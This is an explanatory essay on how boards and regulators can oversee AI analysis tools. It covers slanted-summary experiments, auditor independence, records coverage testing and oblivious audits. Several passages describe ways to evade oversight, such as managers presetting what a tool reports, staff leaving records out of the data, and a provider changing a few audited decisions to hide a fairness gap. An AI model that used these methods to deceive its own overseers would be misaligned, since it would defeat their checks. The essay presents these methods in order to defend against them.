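An older argument in economics is more encouraging. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that can hold 100 apples. He knows how many are inside and may stay silent but may not lie. If he says "at least six," a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. He gains nothing by staying silent,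 so he reveals the number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with many pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that makes his product look worse than the full truth would. But buyers who understand his motives can't overvalue products on average. Since no report makes them undervalue a product, none can make them overvalue one either, and they learn everything that matters to their decision. By the same reasoning, directors who treated every gap in a summary as bad news could make management fill the gaps.

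The two theories give such different answers because the information is lost at different points. Grossman's seller already knows the number of apples and decides whether to reveal it. The managers in the launch example decide beforehand what the tool will report, and the tool may never produce anything more detailed than "safe" or "unsafe." A director who asked for all of the tool's findings would receive 100 labels, with no gap to make her suspicious, so she has to ask for the test results behind the labels.

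Skepticism also works only when she can verify the claims. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best in the world. "The relief valve passed its pressure test on May 3" is like the diamond's weight, while "the plant has a strong safety culture" is closer to the boast. Milgrom points out that his result rests on a stronger assumption, that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

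The argument most often fails here for an overseer, because she may not know which records exist. In a version of the example where 70 of the 100 launches are safe, the managers show the board every test a launch passed and stay silent otherwise. If engineers tested all 100 launches, silence always means a failed test, and the board rejects those 30 launches. If they tested only 40, and 28 passed and 12 failed, the board sees no result for the 12 failures or the 60 untested launches, 42 of which are safe. A launch with no result is then 58% likely to be safe, so the board approves it. The board has reasoned correctly but approves all 12 launches that the managers knew had failed. With a list of which launches the engineers had tested, it could have identified those 12.

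Limited attention causes a different problem, which affects every summary. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts, and showed that the salesman can then report just the most favorable ones. If a launch has 40 test results and the summary has room for 5, the board sees the best 5. A skeptical director can infer that the other 35 are no better than the worst one she has seen, but she can't tell whether they are slightly worse or disastrous.

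People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what they hadn't seen unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Directors seldom get such feedback, since an unsafe product may take years to hurt someone.

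In another experiment, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, let senders choose which verifiable evidence to show from a larger pool. Picking favorable evidence often distorted communication more than withholding evidence did. A 2024 version of the paper also reported that some receivers partly overlooked that the evidence had been selected. A summary that looks complete may therefore mislead more than one with obvious gaps, because a reader watching for gaps has no reason to suspect it.

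### How much summaries move readers

Two recent experiments measured the effect of slanted AI summaries. In both, readers also saw the material being summarized, so the results help show whether access to the originals protects people from being misled.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran a preregistered trial, publishing their main hypotheses in advance. In April 2025 they recruited 2,004 US adults and showed each of them a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results, of which four covered benefits, four covered harms and four were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only the results. The rest also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told the model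 to cover only benefits or only harms, and the summaries contained only information from the results.

The participants then rated the topic on a six-point scale. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits were 0.38 points more favorable and those who read about harms were 0.40 points less favorable. Whoever chose the slant could therefore move the average reader's rating by almost 0.8 points. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary, and would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 60th percentile for benefits or the 40th for harms.

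Shifts of that size matter most when opinion is divided. If attitudes in a large group follow a bell curve, a shift toward yes of a quarter of a standard deviation raises the share who would vote yes from 50% to about 60%, or from 5% to about 8%.

The summaries had less effect on what people said they would do. Summaries of harms shifted participants' intentions and their views on regulation by about a third of a point, but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Putting the summary at the top of the page strengthened only its effect on attitudes. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, and people who trusted AI in general were easier to sway.

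The second experiment, *First Impressions*, compared AI summaries with the customer reviews they summarize. Its 278 participants judged four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, as possible purchases for a friend. They rated each product on five-point scales after reading its description, and again after seeing an AI summary and four reviews, shown one after the other. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative.

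On average, the summary shifted people's opinion of the product by 0.64 points in the direction of its slant. In the fitted model, the shift was about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had much the same influence in either order, and when the reviews and summary disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews.

Many participants did not seem to notice the summary's effect. It moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6%. This comparison was not preregistered, and it is inexact because participants ranked how helpful each source was rather than how much it influenced them. Someone could find a summary unhelpful and still know that it had changed her mind. Even so, if a director says she doesn't pay much attention to the AI summary, that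 is weak evidence that it hasn't affected her.

Negative summaries moved people more than positive ones, and much more when they came first. A company that slants its own board's tool will usually want a positive summary. That slant can still mislead the board, because it mostly works by removing bad news, and the experiment suggests that the bad news would have changed the readers' minds.

### From online volunteers to professional overseers

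The participants in both experiments were online volunteers with little at stake, not directors, regulators or investigators. In the search trial, half finished the whole study in less than five minutes, and no one could open the results to read further. Directors have legal duties, more time and the right to question the people responsible for a document. Many also know the business well, which should protect them somewhat, since familiarity weakened the effect of the summaries of benefits.

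Other differences make overseers more vulnerable. The volunteers had 12 short search results or four reviews in front of them, while a director may have a summary of several thousand pages that they can't realistically read in full. In the shopping experiment, customer reviews could correct a first impression only because everyone had to read them. Directors also get summaries on the subjects they know least about, because that is where they most need help. And both experiments used openly one-sided summaries, which an experienced reader might notice more easily than an email left out of a summary.

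These effects probably run in the same direction for professionals, but their sizes may differ. A board shouldn't assume that its own tool shifts opinion by a quarter of a standard deviation, or that expertise eliminates the shift. The finding about order is the easiest to use. A director can read a few of the source records and write down how she would vote before she opens the summary. If her vote then changes, she can look for the fact that changed it and check it in the records.

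## Deciding who appoints, pays and instructs the analyst

The managers in the launch example could mislead the board because they designed the tool. A board can instead have an analyst (a person or firm) set up the tool, run it and report the results. This only helps if the analyst doesn't depend on the managers. An analyst who hopes the managers will hire her again next year may choose settings they like, even if nobody asks her to.

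### Five ways to appoint an analyst

Management, a board committee or a regulator can appoint the analyst. Companies can also pay into a shared fund that hires analysts for all of them, or a random draw can assign analysts to companies. An overseer can combine the two, using the fund to pay analysts and the draw to assign them.

| Who appoints | Access | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Immediate, because staff already run the systems | Knows the business and its jargon | Days |
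| Board committee | Good, if the committee can order staff to cooperate | Usually has to hire it | Weeks |
| Regulator | Compulsory, where the law allows | Limited by its staff and budget | Often months |
| Pooled fund | Depends on what the companies agreed to when they joined | Can keep specialists on call | Slow to set up, then quick |
| Random draw | Needs a rule that the company must admit whoever wins the draw | Varies with the list of candidates | A quick draw, then time to learn the business |

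Management's own analyst is good enough for routine questions, such as which plants are late with their paperwork, but a poor choice for questions about management itself. Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that outsiders don't see internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

For most boards, the practical choice is a committee of directors who don't work for the company. The committee may not be independent in practice if the chief executive's office draws up the shortlist and approves the invoices, so it needs to have its own budget and run its own search.

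A regulator can demand access but may not have the staff to carry out inspections. In India, 5,671 of the state pollution boards' 11,562 posts were vacant, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The government turned to private auditors partly to fill that gap, which raised the question of who should choose and pay them.

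### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should appoint, pay and instruct the analyst comes from factory audits rather than AI. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Under a 1996 court order, highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visited three times to measure air and water pollution.

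Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that otherwise looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

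The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
3. They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about the checks but not which plants the engineers would visit.
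4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers put the figure at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The four changes cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

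Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. A board that picks an analyst with an excellent reputation could still get a flattering report if management can replace the analyst next year.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly.

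The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Similarly, a more accurate AI summary may not change how managers run a plant if the board never acts on what it reads.

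### Which change did the work

The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They expected each change to depend on the others. An auditor with a higher fee but no checks could keep the money and still invent the readings. Checks alone would be weak if auditors could still win business by being known as lenient, and assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the work.

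Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But the researchers introduced the bonus for the whole group at once, so something else that changed at the same time might have caused the jump.

A reform in Italy gives better evidence of the effect of appointment alone. Italian mayors used to choose the auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. In 2011 the national government replaced this system with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that changed early with towns still waiting. The share of auditors who got a second term fell from 57% to 1%, while towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. Healthier budgets are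 only indirect evidence of more honest auditing, and the reform also brought in many new auditors. Still, the effects were larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could be reappointed, which suggests that the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient.

The people under review may try to take back the power to choose their reviewer. In 2019, large Italian towns regained the right to pick the head of their audit committees. Gujarat eventually redesigned its scheme in response to the experiment, Mongabay India reports, but India's national audit rules of 2025 left payment to later government guidelines.

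### Applying the results to an analysis tool

A board could copy most of the Gujarat package. Suppose it wants an analyst to rate 1,000 incident reports for severity. It finds four qualified firms, picks one at random and pays a fixed fee from its own budget. After the firm submits its ratings, the board picks 200 reports at random and has a second firm rate them from the original files. If the second firm finds that 30 of the 200 deserved a higher rating, the board can estimate that the first firm underrated about 150 of the 1,000.

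The second firm should use a different model and get the files from the plants' own systems, since the Gujarat engineers measured the pollution themselves instead of just rereading the auditors' paperwork.

An accuracy bonus is harder to copy because two careful readers may disagree about whether a failed valve test is a 3 or a 4, whereas two people can measure a pollutant's concentration. A bonus for matching the second firm's rating could teach the first firm to guess that rating. The bonus works better for facts, such as whether the summary mentioned that the valve failed twice.

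The low audit prices in Gujarat are also a warning sign. If an analyst offers to review 200,000 documents for less than processing them would cost, the board should ask how many the tool will read.

### What financial auditing requires

A random draw is rare in company life. In financial auditing, the company normally hires and pays its auditor, and the rules try to limit the damage. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the main requirements:

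- An auditor may not have a direct financial stake in the client.
- An audit firm should not depend too heavily on one client. The usual warning level is 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees.
- A firm has to keep its auditing separate from consulting and other services, so that it doesn't review its own work or soften an audit to win a larger contract.
- People who move between an audit firm and a client must wait through a cooling-off period.

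After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors at regular intervals, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues regard the remaining conflict of interest as serious because the client can still replace its auditor.

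These rules are easy to apply to the supplier of an analysis tool. Suppose a software firm earns $40 million a year, $6 million of it from one company, mostly for the system in which managers record incidents. If that company's board hires the firm to analyze those incidents, the firm reaches the 15% level and also has a reason not to report that its own system loses records.

### Proposals for AI companies

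Brundage and colleagues want similar rules for audits of leading AI companies, in which outsiders would check safety and security claims against confidential information. Developers currently take part voluntarily and negotiate most of the terms in private. An evaluator who publishes harsh findings may worry about losing access to the next model, even if nobody has threatened to withhold it.

The paper proposes that lead auditors hold no shares directly in the company they audit, and that other team members disclose any they hold. Fees should not depend on the findings. Cooling-off periods should apply both to company staff who become auditors and to auditors who join the company. A public register would list conflicts of interest, and standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for disclosure of the procedural terms, including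 who carried out the assessment, when and how.

They are less definite about payment. They list insurers, industry-wide levies, business customers and funds run by a regulator as possible sources, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence about how well each would work. They cite the conflicts that arise when companies choose their auditors as a reason to make progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

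More independent audits also cost more. By the paper's rough estimates, a basic audit would take a few weeks or months, cost $300,000 to $600,000, and accept most company statements at face value. An audit that relied mainly on direct evidence would take several months and cost $1 million or more. The company could pay for either. Someone else would have to pay at the next level, which the researchers consider very difficult today. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI companies, so their proposals are informed, but they could also gain from more demand for audits.

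### When independence excludes the experts

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude the people who know most. An engineer who helped build a company's monitoring system will notice gaps that an outsider would miss, but she may hold shares she can't sell quickly because the company is private. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organizations dedicated to evaluating the safety of leading AI systems. Excluding everyone with a connection to a developer could leave too few people to do the work.

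The Italian evidence supports part of this objection. In a later summary of the study, Vannutelli reports that the benefits of random assignment increased with auditors' expertise, which suggests a trade-off between avoiding bias and keeping information. But expertise is different from familiarity with the client. The reform added almost 14,000 new auditors to the list. They had never audited a town but had as much general accounting experience as the old ones. In small towns, most of the improvement came where the draw assigned one of these new auditors.

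An overseer can therefore require technical skill but not inside experience, and can bring in insiders for limited tasks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions while someone without their ties leads the audit. A former plant engineer, for example, could explain what the codes in an incident database mean but would not decide which incidents count as serious. The lead analyst might still become a figurehead while a subcontractor with a conflict of interest does all the real work. Requiring the lead to sign the findings makes it riskier for the lead to accept that role.

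With enough time, an outside analyst can also learn some of what an insider knows. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's business. A non-renewable three-year term would give an analyst time to learn without giving her a reason to please the company as the term ends.

### Terms to put in writing

An independent analyst can still end up with instructions from management. The overseer should settle at least these points in the contract, before anyone has seen a result:

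- The overseer approves the system prompt and every later change to it. Management may propose changes in writing, and the analyst keeps all the versions.
- The analyst and the overseer can read the logs of questions and answers. Management can't, unless the overseer agrees.
- The analyst may choose which employees to question and may speak to them without a manager present. If the company refuses a request, it gives a reason, and the report includes the refusal.
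- The company may ask for redactions, but the overseer decides. She sees the full text and keeps a list of what the analyst removed.
- The company may correct factual errors in a draft by a fixed date. The final report includes its objections, and the overseer decides what to publish.
- The fee is fixed, and only the overseer can end the contract early.

Each of these has a drawback. Employees may want a lawyer with them, and a company has a legitimate interest in keeping its security plans out of a published report. The overseer can write down exceptions in advance, which makes it harder for management to invent new ones when the findings are bad. Brundage and colleagues also argue that when a company withholds information without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors already do. This gives the company a reason to cooperate even if the overseer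 can't force it to.

### Access to the staff

Employees can point an analyst to records that no search would find, but they take a risk if they don't know what they are allowed to say. A dispute at OpenAI shows how serious that risk can be. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but it gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

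The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the group the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that how OpenAI communicated about the firings had discouraged others from speaking openly.

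The public record doesn't show who is right. An employee can share too much with an outside investigator, and a company can use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for being candid. Either way, colleagues who see three people lose their jobs may say less to the next investigator, who may not be able to tell that they are holding back.

A contract can reduce this risk by stating which subjects staff may discuss, how they should share sensitive files and whom they can ask when unsure. It should also protect anyone who follows those rules, and require the company to tell the overseer if it disciplines an employee who dealt with the analyst. These terms would not prevent every dispute, and OpenAI says its policies were already clear. But the overseer could compare the employee's conduct with the written agreement, instead of having to choose between the company's account and the employee's.

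### Disclosing the terms on an audit card

Readers who never see the contract still need to know what it allowed. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany evaluations of AI systems. It covers who did the work, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the result. For each part, the evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

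The card was designed for tests of AI models, but an analyst could adapt it to a board's tool. A card for the chemical company might look like this:

| Part of the card | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Three analysts from an outside firm. One worked for the company until last year and only explains database codes. |
| What | Safety incidents at four plants from January to December, excluding contractors' records. The findings expire if the model or system prompt changes. |
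| How | The safety committee approved the system prompt and two later changes. All three versions are attached. |
| Access and resources | Incident database and plant mailboxes, for 60 days. The company allowed 12 of the 15 staff interviews requested. |
| Integrity | The committee drew the firm by lot from four candidates and pays a fixed fee. The company provides 4% of the firm's income. Management can't read the logs. |
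| Review and communication | A second firm rated 200 reports again. The committee approved nine redactions and decides what to publish. |

Few published evaluations come close to this. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, from both developers and outside evaluators, from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each part of the card. The average score was 0.15 for selection and payment and 0.35 for access and resources. Three reports gave partial information on selection and payment, and the other 17 gave none.

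The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so an evaluation with no outside review could earn full marks for that part if the evaluators said there was none and explained why. A complete card can also describe a poor arrangement, so a director still has to read the entries and ask about them. For the card above, she could start by asking about the three interviews the company refused.

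## Checking the records the tool reads

An independent analyst with a good contract still depends on the records she receives. Suppose the chemical company has 200 incident reports from the past five years, 60 of them serious. Its staff load 150 into the tool and leave out the other 50, including 40 serious ones. The tool reads every file correctly and finds that 20 of 150 incidents, or 13%, were serious, when the true figure is 30%. A better model or a fairer system prompt would give the same answer, because the staff left out the reports before the tool read anything.

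An overseer needs to know whether anyone could have altered the records and whether the records cover what matters. All 150 reports may be genuine and unaltered and still mislead the board if they leave out something important.

Ghanem gives an example from a company whose software monitored 3,413 public addresses online. The software read at most 8,388,608 bytes from each, and at 74 addresses it stopped at exactly that limit, so the company had to assume that it had saved only the beginning. A digital signature on such a file would prove that nobody had changed it since, but the file is evidence only about the part that the software read. Ghanem's protocol lets an auditor use a record to draw conclusions about anything beyond its contents only if the record states its scope, including what the collector excluded.

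### Testing coverage from outside

A company can only list the exclusions it knows about and is willing to admit. To find the others, an overseer needs a source that the company did not select. Serious incidents often leave traces elsewhere, such as ambulance call-outs, insurance claims, complaints to the regulator or invoices from the contractor who tests the valves. She can use one of these as follows:

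1. Get the full list directly from the outside body, for the same plants and dates.
2. Take a copy of the tool's data before anyone at the company learns which items she will check.
3. Number the items on the outside list and let a random-number generator pick 100.
4. Look for each item in the copy. Asking the tool is not enough, because its search can miss a file that is there.
5. Ask the company to explain every item that is missing or incomplete.

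The test has to start from the outside list. If she picked 100 files from the tool's data and traced them back to the originals, she would learn whether those files were genuine, but she could not find files missing from the data.

Suppose she finds all 100. If a share *m* of the listed items is missing from the tool's data, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *m*)^100. With 1% missing, that chance is 37%, so a clean result would not be unusual. With 3% missing, it is just under 5%, so she can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% are missing. For clean samples of other sizes, dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same limit as the exact formula.

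| Items sampled | Items missing | Share that may be missing overall, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | Up to 14% |
| 100 | 0 | Up to 3% |
| 100 | 1 | Up to 4.7% |
| 100 | 2 | Up to 6.2% |
| 300 | 0 | Up to 1% |

The size of the collection barely affects these limits, but it does affect how many reports could be missing. Three percent of 2,000 reports is 60, and those 60 could be the most serious ones. Suppose the outside list has 2,000 incidents, 50 of which sent someone to the hospital, and staff have removed the reports on 10 of those 50. A random sample of 100 from the whole list has only a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10. A random sample of 20 from the hospital cases has a 99.7% chance. The overseer should therefore sample the most serious incidents separately, or check all of them if there are few enough.

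A clean result also applies only to the kind of incident on the outside list. Ambulance call-outs, for example, won't include a valve failure that hurt no one, though the testing contractor's invoices may.

### When the company draws the sample

The 3% limit holds only if the items were picked at random. If the company's staff pick them, they can take all 100 from the reports they loaded, and the test will find no gaps even if half of all reports are missing. A random sample would have found about 50. The board would see "100 out of 100" whether the records were complete or the staff had picked only reports they loaded, so it needs to ask who picked the sample.

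Sampling at random from the company's own incident register is better, but it only shows whether the register and the tool's data agree. An incident that a supervisor never entered in the register will probably be missing from both. If an overseer names her 100 items before she receives the data, staff could add those files and no others. METR also had to check the coverage of the transcripts it worked from, which OpenAI had selected.

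### What financial auditors must do

Financial auditors face this problem whenever they use a client's invoices or shipping records. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, an auditor who uses information produced by the company must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough. For example, a table of incidents by plant could be accurate and complete but not detailed enough to show that one manager had waived most of the safety tests.

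A newer rule covers electronic information, such as bank records, that reaches the auditor through the company. It applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. According to PCAOB (2025), auditors must learn where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, and then do their own testing.

In August 2026, the board that writes international auditing standards proposed a revised standard on audit evidence (IAASB, 2026). It is taking comments until December 15, 2026, and aims to finish the standard in late 2027.

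These standards bind only auditors of financial statements, but directors who use an AI tool could adopt the same tests. Testing controls in place of data calls for care, because a control is only as independent as the people who carry it out. For example, a supervisor who confirms each upload may report to the managers under review. Even professional auditors often do this testing poorly. PCAOB inspectors linked 17% of the deficiencies they identified in the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles to weak testing of company data or the controls over it.

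### Facebook's missing users

Social Science One, a research consortium, gave academics data on how often people saw, clicked and shared links on Facebook. In February 2020, Facebook supplied a version that left out US users with no detectable political leanings, about half of its US users. At least 110 researchers received the flawed data and dozens of papers relied on it, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

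Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino in Italy found the gap about 18 months later, when he compared the data with figures that Facebook had published on its most popular posts (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Facebook acknowledged that it had excluded the users by accident, apologized, and said a correction would take weeks. One researcher apparently worried that the company was undermining the research on purpose.

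That is unlikely, because the error made Facebook look worse than it was. *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data, and the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%.

A rule disclosed by Facebook distorted the data more. To protect privacy, Facebook included only links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times. Fake news made up 2.5% of clicks in a representative sample of users, so even the corrected data overstated its share almost threefold. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, a study of data from 46 countries, found that the rule also combined with changes to Facebook's feed to produce nearly identical trends over time in very different countries. Overseers therefore need to estimate the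 effect of an exclusion even when they accept the reason for it.

### A change during the 2020 election study

Data can also be accurate but come from an unusual period. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, researchers working with Meta showed some Facebook users posts in chronological order, while others kept the feed arranged by Facebook's algorithm. The resulting 2023 paper in *Science* reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithm's feed.

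But around the start of November, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the algorithm to make untrustworthy election news less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, noticed that the changes overlapped with the experiment and that the paper about the experiment had not reported them. They checked a different Meta dataset and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views had dropped by about 24% after the election.

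If the changes cut the algorithm's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the time-ordered feed, the difference between the feeds would have been roughly 22% with the normal algorithm, instead of 40.9%. The real correction is uncertain because the changes began more than a month into the experiment and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently.

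Meta told *Science* that it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time, according to Graham's *Is big tech harming society?* (2024). Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The researchers replied that they had compared the feeds as they were at the time and stood by their conclusions. The editor of *Science* decided that no correction was warranted but published an editorial to alert readers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

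Meta had an obvious reason to act during an election, and nobody has shown that it meant to influence the study. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not register major changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew about a study could change its algorithm to get better results. An overseer can guard against this by asking for a dated list of operational changes and by examining records from months before the company knew about the review.

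A July 2026 paper from the same Meta project found that untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) explains that the paper counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice. The article cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. A board would have the same problem if its tool counted only incidents that managers had confirmed.

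### Making records hard to alter

A company can help overseers detect later edits to its records by sending a digest of each day's records to an outside witness. A digest is a short code computed from a file, and it will almost certainly change if someone edits even one letter. The witness never has to read the records. Comparing file sizes is a poor substitute because it can miss edits. In Ghanem's example, 294 of the 298 pages whose contents had changed were still exactly the same length.

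A witness cannot tell whether a record was already false when the company committed to it. Attested hardware addresses this problem by running a program in a protected part of a computer, where the operator cannot secretly replace it. The hardware also produces a signed statement of which program created each record. This makes it much harder to invent a record, but the overseer still has to trust the hardware's maker, and an attacker who broke into the protected part could forge records. Witnessed logs and attested hardware correspond to the two highest evidence grades.

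Neither method improves coverage. If a company installs protected sensors on nine of its ten relief valves, it will have good records of those nine and none of the tenth. However, a witness can make the coverage test more reliable. If the company commits to its whole collection before the overseer draws her sample, staff can't secretly add the missing files afterward.

### Audits that hide what the auditor checks

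An overseer can't always take a full copy of the data, and requesting items one at a time reveals what she is checking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this, designed for a regulator who wants to know whether a company's model treats two groups differently, for instance by approving more loans for men than for women.

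In an ordinary audit of this kind, the regulator sends the company a set of cases and receives the model's decisions. If she sends 400 cases, 200 from each group, changing one decision shifts a group's approval rate by half a percentage point. A company whose gap between the two groups' approval rates is one point over the limit can pass by changing two of the decisions it reports, without fixing its model.

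The "oblivious" audit keeps the company from knowing which answers to change:

1. The regulator and the company agree on a larger set of candidate cases, such as 2,000.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the regulator a digest, which commits it to those answers without revealing them.
3. The regulator picks 400 cases at random and requests their answers using a technique called private information retrieval. She encrypts each request, and the company's computer combines it with the entire table to produce an encrypted reply that only she can read. The company can't tell which answer she requested, and she doesn't learn the rest.
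4. She verifies that the replies came from the committed table, then calculates the gap between the groups and compares it with the limit.
5. Among her cases are a few "canaries," whose true answers she already knows, perhaps from the company's public service. If the answer to a canary is different, she knows that the company has manipulated the results.

To pass reliably, the company now has to change answers throughout the table, with a safety margin because it doesn't know which cases the regulator will draw. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect on seven comparisons in three public datasets. They assumed that the company wanted to hide half of its gap and that the candidate set was twice the size of the audit. Three of the comparisons show the range of results.

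| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Chance of detection with 50 canaries, ordinary audit | Chance of detection with 50 canaries, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk scores, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

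The method therefore works best when the company has a large gap to hide. It did poorly on hate speech because the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases, so a few changes were enough to hide it. Using 5 canaries instead of 50 lowers the chance of detection for the criminal risk scores from 90% to 21%.

These figures probably overstate the advantage over an ordinary audit. The company changes four times as many answers, but the table is twice as large, so the share of changed answers only doubles. It doubles because the calculation assumes a cautious company that erases its whole gap instead of half. The paper's formula gives a number of changes that would be enough to pass, but the company may need fewer. A company willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could change about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the canaries would be no more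 likely to expose it.

Retrieving one answer took about 0.12 seconds from a one-gigabyte table and 3.6 seconds from an eight-gigabyte one, so speed is not a serious obstacle. More seriously, the company knows all the candidate cases and can treat them differently from its real customers' cases. The regulator also needs the power to make the company take part, and a candidate set that resembles the company's actual business. Godinot and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

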